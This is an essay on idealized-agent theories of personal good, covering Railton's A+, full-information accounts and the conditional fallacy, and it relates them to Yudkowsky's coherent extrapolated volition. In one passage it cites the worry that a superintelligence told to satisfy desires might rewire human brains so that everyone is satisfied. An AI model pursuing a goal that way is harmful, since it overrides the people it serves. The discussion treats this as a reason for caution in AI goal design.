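# Coherent extrapolated volition and the idealized agent A+: what people would want if they knew more

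## Desires, mistaken desires and the idealized self

In moral philosophy, an idealized agent is an imagined version of a person who knows more and reasons better than the actual person. Some philosophers use idealized agents to explain what is good for someone. They mean well-being, or non-moral good, which is what makes a person's life go well for that person and may differ from what the person morally ought to do. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton called the actual person A and the idealized one A+, and identified A's good by asking what A+ would want A to want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related exercise for choosing the goal of a very powerful artificial intelligence.

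Suppose A wants to drink from a glass that he thinks holds water but that actually holds bleach. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 begin with this case in an essay comparing philosophers' theories with Yudkowsky's proposal. A does want to drink from that glass, so if wanting something were enough to make it good for him, a friend who knocked the glass out of his hand would have harmed him.

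We can see what has gone wrong without appealing to an ideal self. A desire, in the broad sense these writers use, is a favorable attitude or inclination toward something, conscious or not. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) sets out the standard view that a desire is fulfilled if the wanted thing happens, even if the person doesn't feel fulfilled. A desire is intrinsic if the person wants something for its own sake, and instrumental if the person wants it only as a means to something else. In Heathwood's example, a woman wants snow in the mountains only for the sake of her ski trip. She has to cancel the trip, so when the snow falls, her desire is fulfilled but does her no good. A's desire for the glass is also instrumental, because he wants a drink of water and falsely believes that the glass of bleach contains it.

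Perhaps it is enough to count only intrinsic desires and use the facts to work out which means serve them. That handles the bleach case and many everyday mistakes. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, describe Ahmed, who wants to catch the 7pm train and thinks he must leave the house at 6. He would otherwise like to stay home longer, and he could in fact leave at 6.30 and still catch the train. His preference for leaving at 6 is therefore defective by his own standards.

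Counting only intrinsic desires doesn't solve the problem when an intrinsic desire itself depends on ignorance. Heathwood imagines that he badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so a theory that counts all intrinsic desires counts this one. Heathwood thinks a desire theorist can accept this, because eating the pie is good in itself but bad overall, since it frustrates so many later desires, such as the desire not to feel sick. The more usual response has been to change which desires count. Ignorance can also prevent someone from having a desire. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, supposes that he would love pineapple if he tasted it but currently has no desire to. His indifference hardly shows that eating pineapple would not be good for him.

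### Subjectivism and the full information account

An objective theory of well-being could handle all these cases without informed desires. On such a theory, at least some things are good or bad for a person independently of his attitudes toward them. One could hold, for example, that health is good for A whatever he wants, and that bleach is bad for him because it destroys his health. The philosophers who turned to an idealized self mostly wanted to correct A's mistakes while still letting his own attitudes determine what is good for him.

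The starting point is subjectivism, the view that things are good for a person because of that person's desires or other favoring attitudes. As Sobel stresses, subjectivists hold that the right sort of desire makes a thing good for someone. An objectivist can agree that people tend to want what is good for them, but treat the wanting as evidence that something is good. Part of subjectivism's appeal, which Heathwood reports and finds hard to resist, is that it is difficult to believe we benefit a woman by giving her things she does not care about and never will.

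A full information account is a form of subjectivism on which the desires that count are those the person would have if fully informed. We imagine giving A, as he is, accurate information about the world and about what each option open to him would be like, and look at what he then prefers. Usually only some of those preferences bear on his well-being, since a fully informed person may still want to sacrifice himself for someone else. Most versions also require rationality. Greaves and Lederman give the example of someone who prefers ice cream to pie, pie to cake, and cake to ice cream. No ranking of outcomes as better and worse can match these circular preferences, and learning more about desserts might not resolve them.

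A subjectivist may include only non-evaluative facts in the information, such as how the pie tastes or what cherries will do to this person's body. Rawls imagined a gifted man whose one aim in life is to count blades of grass. If the theorist included "counting grass is a worthless way to live" among the facts, the man's informed self might well give it up, but the theory would then rest on a value judgment that did not come from the man's desires. Greaves and Lederman rule out conditions of this kind for the same reason.

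### From Mill to Harsanyi

The idea that a well-placed person's preferences can settle what is good is much older than the name "full information". In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill proposed ranking the quality of pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one pleasure, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation, that one is more desirable. If they disagree, the majority decides. A fool's preference for remaining a fool doesn't count, because he knows only his own side of the question. Mill contributed the idea that acquaintance with the options qualifies a person's preference to settle which is better. His account still differs considerably from A+, because his judges are other people and they rank only pleasures. Mill continued to treat pleasure and freedom from pain as the only things desirable as ends.

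In *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), Henry Sidgwick asked how a single person's desires relate to that person's good. He began from Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires. Sidgwick objected that what a man desires is only his apparent good, and may disappoint him when he gets it. He therefore replaced the desired with the desirable, which he defined as what a person would desire if he had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of having it. The emotional part matters because a man can foresee that champagne will disagree with him and drink it anyway if the bad effects are not, in Sidgwick's phrase, "fore-felt".

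Sidgwick then noticed that some conduct changes what people want, so that a man may sink into the life of a contented pig and never regret it. Later satisfaction therefore cannot be the test of a person's good. His final formula instead defines a man's future good on the whole as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and adequately realized in imagination, all the consequences of every line of conduct open to him. This is already most of a full information account, and Sidgwick pointed out that it defines a person's good entirely in terms of fact, actual or hypothetical, with no separate judgment of value. But he preferred to define that good as what one would desire if one's desires were in harmony with reason, because he thought it closer to common sense to say that the desire for one's own good carries authority.

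In *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), John Rawls (1999) applied Sidgwick's idea to whole plans of life. A plan is rational for a person if it passes two tests. First, it must fit certain principles of rational choice, such as taking the most effective means to an end, or choosing a trip to Paris over one to Rome if Paris would achieve everything Rome would and more. Many plans pass this test, and the principles rank none of them above the others. Second, it must be the one among these plans that the person would choose with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences. That plan determines his good, and his particular aims are rational if the plan makes room for them. Rawls thus separated two tests that Sidgwick's formula combines.

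In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt turned the idea into something closer to a psychological test. He held that a desire is rational if it would survive cognitive psychotherapy, his name for a process in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Sidgwick had spoken of perfect foresight, but Brandt described a causal process that might extinguish some desires, so which desires survive is partly an empirical question.

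In the essay "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour" (1982), the economist John Harsanyi used informed desire in a theory of what people owe one another. His utilitarianism defined the good of society by people's preferences, but he thought it absurd that we should have the same duty to satisfy an utterly unreasonable want as a reasonable one. He also accepted a principle he called preference autonomy, that only a person's own wants can finally decide what is good for him. To reconcile the two, he distinguished manifest preferences, which show in behavior and may rest on false beliefs, poor logic or passing emotion, from true preferences, which the person would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi counted only true preferences toward the good of society, and he excluded even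 those that came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, because he held that goodwill toward one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another.

### Railton, Sobel and Yudkowsky

Railton acknowledged a debt to Brandt's work on rational desire, adding that Brandt would probably think much of the result wrong-headed. He made the familiar complaint that ordinary wants "frequently reflect ignorance, confusion, or lack of consideration", but he changed the question to what an idealized agent, A+, would want A to want if he found himself in A's place, rather than what he would want for himself. A+ has full information, full powers of imagination and faultless instrumental reasoning. Philosophers now call this kind of view an ideal advisor theory, a label that crazy88 and Muehlhauser take from Connie Rosati.

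David Sobel has both criticized and defended the appeal to informed desires, which causes some confusion. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable, and later writers still answer his objections first. Fifteen years later, in "Subjectivism and Idealization", he defended the use of informed desires against David Enoch, who had argued that a subjectivist has no good reason to idealize. Sobel replied that information helps a person understand his options more accurately, and that a subjectivist can care about this without assuming that some options are good independently of anyone's desires. The later paper does not withdraw the earlier one. A subjectivist can have a sound reason to consult informed desires even if nobody manages to say, for every case, what a fully informed person would desire.

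Yudkowsky's practical problem was to say what a superintelligent machine should do, supposing that someone had already solved the technical problem of giving it a stable goal. Telling it to satisfy people's desires looks dangerous. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, point out that the easiest way for a powerful enough optimizer to follow that instruction might be to rewire human brains so that everyone is perfectly satisfied lying quietly on the ground. They recommend theories based on idealized preferences as a more promising place to start.

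Yudkowsky introduces volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what a person wants once mistakes are corrected, so Fred's volition is for box B. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) builds on this idea by having an AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. The AI would then act where many of these extrapolated volitions strongly agree and no strong disagreement counters them.

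Philosophers usually intend an ideal advisor theory as an account of what a person's good is, so it must give a plausible answer in every case. crazy88 and Muehlhauser argue that when an AI applies CEV to one person, CEV serves instead as a method for finding out what is of value to that person. The method only has to be accurate enough to be useful, so an occasional error need not disqualify it. They also distinguish two ways of constructing the better-informed self. Idealization describes a version of the person with certain perfect features, regardless of how that version might come about. Extrapolation starts from the person as he is now and works out what he would become or want through specified changes. CEV uses extrapolation, as do some ideal advisor theories.

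### The procedure in steps

Despite these differences, one sequence of steps describes most of what the accounts propose, though few of them include every step. The example of A and his glass can illustrate this sequence too.

1. Start from A's desires as they are. He wants to drink from this glass, he wants water, and presumably he wants not to be poisoned.
2. Add information and reasoning power. Railton adds all the information there is; Yudkowsky's AI adds what it knows and what further thought would bring. Either way, the improved A knows about the bleach.
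3. Ask about A's situation. The improved A has no use for a warning about the glass. The question is what he would want for the A who is standing at the table with a false belief, and the answer is that A should leave the glass alone and get some water.
4. Resolve conflicts. The glass presents none worth mentioning, but a choice of career or country might. A's informed wants can pull against one another, and they can clash with other people's. Railton lets ties within a person stand: if A+ finds several sets of wants equally appealing, they are equally good for A. Harsanyi combines the true preferences of different people into a social total, while CEV looks for agreement.
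5. Act. Theories of well-being can stop before this point, because they only have to say what is good for A. An AI cannot, and knowing what someone wants leaves open what to do about it. Yudkowsky lists six things a helper might do for Fred: advise him to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time. The last would be a poor way to treat a man holding a glass of bleach.

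## What is added to a person A to make A+

The second of those steps, adding information and reasoning power, can be small or large. A friend who reads A the label on the bottle adds a little information. In "Moral Realism", Railton adds much more. He gives an actual person "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and full factual and "nomological" information about his body, psychology, abilities, circumstances and history, meaning both the facts and the laws that govern them. The resulting A+ has "complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his environment", and his instrumental rationality, the ability to choose effective means to his ends, has no defects.

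The items on this list correct different mistakes. Factual information corrects A's false belief about the glass. But knowing that the glass holds bleach would not save him if he didn't know what bleach does to a stomach, so he needs the laws as well. He needs the cognitive powers because information is no use to someone who can't follow it. Shemmer (2011) observes in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that a person might receive all the relevant facts and still fail to learn from them.

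Imagination and vividness are added for people like Sidgwick's champagne drinker, who foresees the bad effects of drinking but doesn't feel them in advance. Shemmer gives the example of choosing between two films, where a person needs to know how each film would affect him, as well as knowing about the films and understanding what he knows. He develops a version of the theory in which the informed self must have experienced all the lives open to him. Railton doesn't require this experience. He relies on A+ to imagine those lives, and a separate difficulty is whether any single mind could do so.

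Nothing on the list makes A+ kinder than A or gives him better taste. Railton accepts that some people may therefore have an interest in things the rest of us find repulsive. We can still object that a cruel desire is morally bad or that a philistine one has no aesthetic value. But he thinks it would be wishful thinking to insist that such things could never be part of anyone's good.

### Lonnie and the reduction basis

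Railton's example is Lonnie, who is traveling abroad and feels miserable. He wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He is homesick but also dehydrated, as tourists often are without being able to tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows that plenty of clear liquid would soon help, even with the homesickness, and how distasteful Lonnie would find it. He might therefore want himself, if he were in Lonnie's place, to want clear liquids rather than milk.

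Railton thinks Lonnie-Plus would choose clear liquids for Lonnie because they are already good for him. He compares desires to tastes. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of properties of the sugar, the person and the surroundings. Railton calls such a set of underlying facts a reduction basis. The reduction basis for Lonnie-Plus's verdict includes Lonnie's constitution, his existing tastes, his ability to acquire new ones, the effects of further dehydration and the drinks he can get. These facts give Lonnie what Railton calls an objective interest in clear liquids, and they explain why Lonnie-Plus would favor them.

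Railton offers an analogy with radioactive decay. Suppose someone who knew all the relevant physics would assign a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. The physical facts, not her judgment, make the probability one fifth, and they also explain why she would arrive at that number.

On Railton's account, something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of A's objective interests, which are ranked from better to worse according to A+'s views. This is an unusual kind of subjectivism, because facts about Lonnie's body and situation are the basis for both what Lonnie-Plus wants for him and what is good for him. The desires still determine which facts belong in that basis. Lonnie's dehydration does, and the color of his suitcase presumably doesn't, because only the dehydration affects what Lonnie-Plus would want for him.

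Railton even thought it might be possible to do without A+ altogether. He worried that there might be no definite fact about what so transformed a person would want, but he suggested two reasons for hope. We often know how a small change in belief would change a desire. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, for example, he would no longer want to act on his craving. And a large change in belief can consist of many small ones, so perhaps we can extrapolate all the way to A+. Railton admitted that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which he called a big "if". Someone who hears about climbing accidents before he sees a mountain might never develop the enthusiasm that another person keeps after hearing the same stories later.

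Railton's other reason is that beliefs and desires seem to vary together. People who want very different careers or ways of life usually believe different things, and their desires tend to become more similar as their beliefs do. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because people also come to believe what suits their desires. If we had a general theory of how beliefs and desires are related, we could apply it directly to the facts about A and stop talking about an imaginary person. Nobody had such a theory in 1986, and Railton did not claim that anyone did.

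### How people come to want what is good for them

Lonnie has no access to Lonnie-Plus, but he can still learn from experience. Railton imagines that he gives in, drinks the milk and feels much worse. Still craving something familiar, he sees a sign for 7-Up, buys a bottle and then another. His mood improves within a few hours. He buys more on the way back to his hotel and wakes up feeling much better. The next time he falls ill abroad, he is somewhat inclined to look for 7-Up, or for the mineral water he used to scorn. After several such trips he actually wants clear liquids when he feels this way, though he may never find out why they help.

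Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism. Through trial and error, people tend to keep the wants that lead to satisfactory results. The mechanism matters to his argument because he was defending realism, the view that there are facts about what is good for someone that don't depend on what anyone thinks. He wanted those facts to help explain what people feel and do. Tad, another dehydrated traveler, happens to want clear liquids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie remains listless. Both men act on their wants, but Tad's fit his interests better. Saying that Tad *believed* his wants fit his interests wouldn't explain why he did better, since Lonnie could have believed the same about the milk.

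Railton argues that Tad's interests can help explain his recovery even though water and dehydration already explain it. He compares interests to chemical valence, the capacity of atoms to combine, which is still a good explanation even though atomic physics underlies it. The comparison helps him only if a theory of interests can organize many cases, as valence does in chemistry. Railton offers some modest predictions, for example that people will usually judge their own interests better than outsiders can, and that they will agree most about what is desirable where they are most alike. He doesn't claim to have shown that these predictions are correct.

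Railton's evidence for the mechanism is mostly evolutionary. Humans act largely on wants rather than instincts, and they could hardly have survived if experience never brought those wants closer to their needs. He says this argument has the same "breezy plausibility" as the argument that our eyes should be able to detect things the size of our predators. He extends the mechanism beyond bodily needs to an undergraduate who expects to become a mathematician, takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy, and comes to prefer the career that suits him better. But the mechanism gets less reliable as a frustrated interest leads less directly to a bad feeling, and a person can live out a normal life without recognizing some of his most basic interests. Through culture we can learn from other people's lives, but we can also learn to want things that are bad for us.

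### How much other philosophers add

Bernard Williams, in "Internal and External Reasons" (1981), requires far less than Railton does. He asks what a person has reason to do, which can differ from what is good for that person. He imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams thinks the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, because his desire to do so depends on a false belief. Williams corrects beliefs like this one, without requiring the man to know everything, and asks what the man could decide to do by deliberating soundly from the motives he already has. Deliberation may include imagining what an option would be like, and it may give him new desires or remove old ones.

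Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy demands more effort from the person but still uses only available information. According to Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person must reflect on this information repeatedly, vividly and at an appropriate time. Brandt rules out evaluative language, reward, punishment, the prestige of a therapist and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because each could introduce values that the facts do not supply. He counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process or be newly produced by it.

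Brandt acknowledged that some desires form so firmly in childhood that no amount of reflection would extinguish them, and that his definition counts them as rational. Sennett objects that it also counts as rational the desires of a compulsive eater who fully understands the dangers, and of an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends and still can't control his drinking. Railton's account handles these cases better. He too expects that a desire may persist after a person learns the facts, but he asks what A+ would want A to want. An A+ who still craved alcohol could want A to be free of the craving.

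Lewis argues in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He takes valuing a thing to be desiring to desire it, and the ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. He is therefore most concerned with imagination and vividness from Railton's list. Sobel reports that Lewis could appeal to ordinary practice, since we often try to imagine something more fully when we are unsure whether it would be good for us.

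Michael Smith includes more in rationality itself. In his contribution to the symposium, he discusses people who judge that something is worth doing but are too depressed, apathetic or exhausted to be motivated to do it. He counts this as irrational, since a perfectly rational agent would be free of such interference. Full information and good means-end reasoning don't obviously rule it out, because someone could know everything and still be too apathetic to care. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith went further and required a fully rational person's desires to be coherent and unified. Such a person might acquire a new, more general desire because it makes sense of several specific ones they already have.

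### Whether A+ may acquire new ultimate desires

On Smith's account, then, reasoning can give someone new ends. It is harder to see how it could do so for A+, whose reasoning is only instrumental. Lonnie's case doesn't help, because he already wants to get better. As Zhuang (2025) points out in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, clear liquids are good for him only as a means to health.

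In the blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, Chappell (2007) asked what A+ adds to the account if A+ must have the same ultimate, or intrinsic, desires as A. We could simply say that A's good is whatever would in fact best fulfill A's ultimate desires. A+ would then be a colorful way of describing the search for means to fulfill them.

That simpler theory handles the milk as easily as the bleach and the train. It can even handle the man who has never tasted pineapple, if he already has an ultimate desire for pleasant tastes. But some people seem to have no desire that would lead them to something they would come to love for its own sake. Zhuang imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. If David is already a music fan, A+ only has to tell him about the festival. But if he has never really listened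 to music and would be overwhelmed by it once he did, the simpler theory may be unable to count music as good for him in itself.

Zhuang thinks letting A+ acquire the new desire creates a different problem. David-Plus might become a fan while the actual David has no feeling for music, and it would be strange to call the festival good for a man who wouldn't enjoy it. This objection seems to overlook part of the reduction basis. Railton includes Lonnie's ability to acquire new tastes among the facts about Lonnie as he is, and David's capacity to be moved by music would count in the same way. If David would be bored at the festival, David-Plus would know that and have little reason to recommend it.

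Zhuang also argues that if outsiders can't tell what David-Plus would want, the account becomes circular, because David's good would depend on personal desires that nothing explains. But outsiders' ignorance does not show that David's desires lack a basis in his psychology, since something can be true even if no one can find it out.

Railton seems to have intended A+ to be able to acquire new ultimate desires. A commenter on Chappell's post suggested that a flood of new information could easily change them, and Chappell replied that Railton had said much the same when Chappell asked him. This fits what Railton wrote in 1986 about someone who learns that, if he were fully informed, he would not want himself to want some object. Such a person would presumably feel that this counts against acting on the desire. Railton allows that reason and logic might not require this response, which could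 be "merely psychological", but says that naturalistic theories of value take such psychological phenomena as basic.

If a psychological change needs no rational justification, A+ could end up with a desire by accident. Chappell supposes that, because of how human minds happen to work, learning all the facts about snails would trigger an ultimate desire to count blades of grass. Rawls's grass counter already had that aim, but here it appears for no intelligible reason, and Chappell thinks it shows only that something in our psychology is "buggy". He would accept a new ultimate desire if it were a rational consequence of the information, but he doesn't see how instrumental rationality alone could produce one.

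Allan Gibbard raised a more realistic worry in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). If a person vividly pictured what everyone's innards are like, he might become too disgusted to eat in company. That does not mean he would be better off eating alone now. This case is harder to dismiss as a malfunction than the one about snails, because the facts are about the people at the table and disgust is a familiar response to them. Requiring information to be relevant to the desire it produces would exclude the wish to count grass but might well allow the disgust.

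In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, Adrian Piper distinguishes two readings of Brandt's test. On what she calls the democratic reading, any desire that survives cognitive psychotherapy is rational, whatever the reason for its survival. She illustrates the elite reading with Mill's judges, whose education and experience let them recognize a pleasure as higher, so their choice doesn't make it higher. The elite reading excludes desires that survive only by accident, which the democratic reading counts as rational, but it seems to need a standard that the person's desires don't supply, and subjectivists were trying to avoid that.

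The commenter on Chappell's post offered two replies on behalf of the full information theorist. One is to accept that counting grass would be in our interest if our psychology really worked that way, but to add that we have little reason to think it does. This is a fair answer to the snails example. It is less reassuring about the innards example, since many people have lost their appetite after thinking about something they would rather not have thought about.

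The other reply is that A+ would know where his new desire came from. If it had arisen in some incomprehensible way from facts about snails, he might well want to be rid of it, and this second desire could outweigh the first. Many of us would react like that if we discovered that a hypnotist had given us a taste for something. But Railton's account doesn't add any concern about the origins of desires. If A doesn't care where his desires come from, A+ may not care either, and then he has no objection to the wish to count grass. Smith's requirement of coherence would give him an objection, because the wish fits nothing else he wants. It might also count against a sudden passion for music in someone whose other desires had nothing to do with music.

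Railton's later essay "Taste and Value", which Chappell quotes, suggests a more promising distinction. Railton asks how learning about the life of Socrates could attract a fool who has no desire to live more reflectively, unless the fool's motivations already contained some potential positive feeling for the information to draw on. Perhaps a new ultimate desire should count only when it develops such a feeling. Chappell thinks the passage makes Railton's position more puzzling, since the new desire then seems to come from something already in the person. The distinction is also hard to state without circularity, because a mind that responds to facts about snails by wanting to count grass has a potential for that desire too. One would have to explain how a latent feeling differs from a mere tendency to form a desire on learning certain facts.

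Some new desires are neither accidents nor requirements of reason. Shemmer imagines that a person's informed self undergoes a religious conversion, which his information permits but does not compel. An A+ who is disgusted by picturing people's innards could still want A, who isn't picturing them, to go out and enjoy his dinner. The convert, however, wants A to convert as well. Converting may be unreasonable from A's point of view, even after he hears that his informed self would want it. Shemmer's solution is that where the information doesn't rationally require a choice, the informed self cannot justifiably want A to do something that it would be unreasonable for A to do.

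## Why A+ is asked what he wants for A

Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, which puts one want inside another. The easiest way to see why he needs such a roundabout question is to start with a simple formula and repair it each time it fails.

### Building the formula

We can start with A's own wants:

*x is good for A if and only if A wants x.*

The glass of bleach refutes this, because A wants to drink from it only by mistake. So we consult A+, who knows what is in the glass:

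*x is good for A if and only if A+ wants x.*

This is close to Sidgwick's formula, and it gives the right answer about the bleach. But A+ is so different from A that the same things may not be good for both. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, borrows an example from James Griffin. A+ no doubt has a refined palate, and he may prize an expensive wine that tastes to A just like a cheap one, but A would gain nothing from it. Shemmer describes an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving complicated theorems. The informed self wants a hard problem to work on, but we learn little from that about what would make the laborer's life go well.

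A+ can also fail to want things that A needs. He never wants more information for himself, because he already has it all. crazy88 and Muehlhauser give the example of someone who wants to see a film but doesn't know when it starts. Suppose that arriving on time is worth 10 to A, arriving at the wrong time is worth nothing, and the trouble of looking up the time subtracts 1. A guess has a 50% chance of being right. A gets 10 − 1 = 9 if he looks up the time and ½ × 10 = 5 on average if he guesses, so he should look it up. A+ already knows the time. He gets 10 if he just goes and 9 if he looks it up first, so he has no wish to look it up.

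Put generally, looking up the time is worthwhile if it costs less than the value of arriving in time multiplied by the chance of guessing wrong. For A that product is 10 × ½ = 5, well above the cost of 1. For A+ the chance of guessing wrong is zero, so he would not accept even the smallest cost. He can still see that A should look it up, which suggests a different question:

*x is good for A if and only if A+ wants A to have x.*

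This deals with the cinema. However, we can want things of other people without wanting them for their sake. In an example of Shemmer's, John wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, and this reveals John's goals, not what is good for the neighbor. A+ might likewise want A to have the expensive wine because he can't bear to think of anyone drinking the cheap one. Railton avoids this by asking A+ to put himself in A's place:

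*x is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want or seek x, were A+ in A's actual condition and circumstances.*

People do something like this when they hand over their car keys before an evening of drinking. A man who does so is sober, but he is deciding for himself as he will be at midnight. He wants the drunken man to take a taxi, and he cares what happens to him because he will be that man. Railton relies on the same kind of concern. In "Facts and Values" (1986), which Sobel quotes, he wrote that such an advisor has "the deepest sort of identification with one's fate" as well as fuller information.

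### The conditional fallacy

Asking A+ what he wants for himself is an example of what Robert Shope in 1978 called the conditional fallacy, a mistake he found in many areas of philosophy. Philosophers often explain a fact by a conditional, a claim about what would happen if something else were true. The explanation fails if making the condition true would change the fact. In the cinema case, A has a good reason to look up the time, and the proposed explanation is that he would want to look it up if he knew everything. But if he knew everything, he would already know the time and have no reason to look it up. The conditional is therefore false, even though A does have the reason.

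In 1999 Robert Johnson used the conditional fallacy against theories that say a person has a reason to do something only if a rational version of that person would be motivated to do it. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, quotes Johnson's explanation that such a theory fails when the person obviously has the reason but the "if" part of the conditional is incompatible with the "then" part. For example, a person may have a reason to find out when a film starts, but a fully informed version of that person would already know and so could not want to find out.

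Bringing in an advisor isn't always enough to avoid the fallacy. Hyun criticizes Kate Manne's view that someone has a reason to do something only if she would be motivated to do it after an ideal advisor had finished reasoning with her. Hyun imagines Ms. Introvert, who gets lonely if she goes too long without talking to anyone but needs weeks to recover from a single conversation. She is lonely now, an old friend is in town, and she has an excellent reason to call. But if an ideal advisor reasoned with her, that conversation would leave her wanting no more company, and she wouldn't want to call. Railton's formula avoids this problem because A+ never speaks to A. A+ considers Ms. Introvert while she is still lonely, and can want her to call.

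### The idealized self as example and as advisor

Michael Smith made a similar distinction about reasons for action in "Internal Reasons" (1995). We can treat a fully rational self as an example and copy what he would do, or as an advisor and do what he would want us to do. Overton (1996), in a review of Smith's paper, says it is better to ask my better self what he would do if he were me than to ask what I would do if I were him.

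*Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) recounts a case that Smith adapts from Gary Watson. A woman suffers a humiliating defeat at squash and is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racket. A fully rational version of her would be calm and would walk over to shake hands. If the actual player did the same, she would get within reach of her opponent and be unable to stop herself from hitting her. Her rational self, advising her with this in mind, would want her to leave the court and calm down. The player may already know exactly what she is likely to do, so the danger doesn't come from ignorance. An idealized self's example can therefore mislead a person when that self lacks her weaknesses, as well as when it lacks her ignorance.

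A reviewer of Smith's *Ethics and the A Priori*, a collection that includes the paper, thinks this is unfair to the example model. The reviewer says that a rational self who is recognizably *this* player might understand her anger and set a suitable example by leaving the court with quiet dignity, and that some people find advice patronizing and respond better to an example. Even if so, Smith is asking what the player should do, and the answer doesn't depend on whether anything would persuade her to do it. And if the rational self takes her temper into account when choosing how to act, rather than acting as he would in his own calm state, he is already doing what Smith wants from an advisor.

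Johnson made a different objection to the advice model in a 1997 paper that Tubert quotes. Smith wanted to connect a person's reasons with motivation, but the fact that the advisor wants the player to leave the court doesn't imply that anyone wants to leave it. The objection is serious if a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it. It is less of a problem for a theory of well-being, because clear liquids could be good for Lonnie even if neither he nor Lonnie-Plus felt like drinking any.

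### Sobel on Williams and Railton

Williams's test for reasons is sound deliberation from existing motives. Sobel argues that this test has the same flaw as Sidgwick's formula, because it depends on what the improved deliberator would himself be moved to do. It therefore misses what Sobel calls fragile reasons, which A has but A+ lacks because becoming A+ destroys them. His example is a distinctive taste that people are glad to have experienced once but never want again. A has a reason to try it because he never has. A+ already has, so he doesn't want it again, but he would recommend it to A.

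Railton's formula can count the taste as good for A, since it relies on A+'s recommendation. Sobel concludes that the best form of subjectivism has to accept some reasons that Williams would have rejected as "external" because the person could not arrive at them from his existing motives. He thinks this is still subjectivism, because A's reasons can depend on A's motives even if no single version of A both has the reason and acts on it.

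Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, replies that Williams never required the deliberator to know everything. A man who learns only that he doesn't know when the film starts can decide to look it up. Someone who learns that a food has a singular taste, and that he has never tried it, can decide to try it. Sobel also suggests that some reasons may be so fragile that nobody could have one and be moved by it at the same time. Robertson answers that even these would not refute Williams, who claims only that if A has a reason, there is some possible situation in which it moves him, not that A must still have the reason in that situation.

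Robertson finds a case that seems to defeat Williams, though she admits it is contrived. Emma's brain prevents her from deliberating soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can deliberate soundly about even one thing. Emma has a reason to take the pill, yet a version of her who could deliberate soundly would not be motivated to take it. An A+ considering Emma as she is would want her to take it. Railton's formula therefore seems to handle a case that Williams's cannot, but the difference is smaller than Sobel supposed, because ordinary cases like the cinema cause trouble only if we insist that the deliberator know everything.

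### What A+ chooses, and what he cannot change

Railton asks what A+ would want A "to want - or, more generally, to seek". This leaves it unclear whether A+ is choosing A's desires, his actions or the outcome. Sobel points out in a footnote that these can differ, since A+ may want A to want one thing because wanting it will lead to another. Suppose A can't sleep because he tries too hard, and A+ knows that he would soon fall asleep if he tried to stay awake. A+ then wants A to want to stay awake. Taken literally, the formula makes staying awake good for A, although A+ wants him to sleep. Replacing "want" with "seek" doesn't help, because A+ also wants A to seek to stay awake. Sobel suggests asking what kind of life A+ wants A to have. That gives the right answer about sleep and nearly returns us to "A+ wants A to have x", with the added condition that A+ must consider A as he is.

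It isn't obvious, though, which facts about A belong to his "actual condition", and the answer determines what A+ wants for him in the cinema case. If A+ could choose anything for A, he would want A to set out at the right time without looking it up, which would be worth the full 10. He settles for 9 only if he must accept A's ignorance as part of that condition.

Even then A+ may know too much, since he has full information about A's psychology and might know which time A would guess. If so, he should want A to look up the time only if A would guess wrong and get nothing. If A would guess right, guessing gives him 10 and looking up the time gives him 9, so A+ should want him to guess. The average of 5 matters only to someone who doesn't know how the guess will turn out. To want A to look up the time in either case, A+ must set aside what he knows about the guess as well as about the film.

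In the comments on *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, Chappell argues that A+ can compartmentalize his knowledge in this way, as children do when they pretend to be someone else. A+ uses what he knows to work out what would be best supposing he didn't know it. He could recommend a course on a fascinating subject that he has already mastered. But he still has to know which facts to use and which to suppose he doesn't know, and Railton's formula doesn't specify this.

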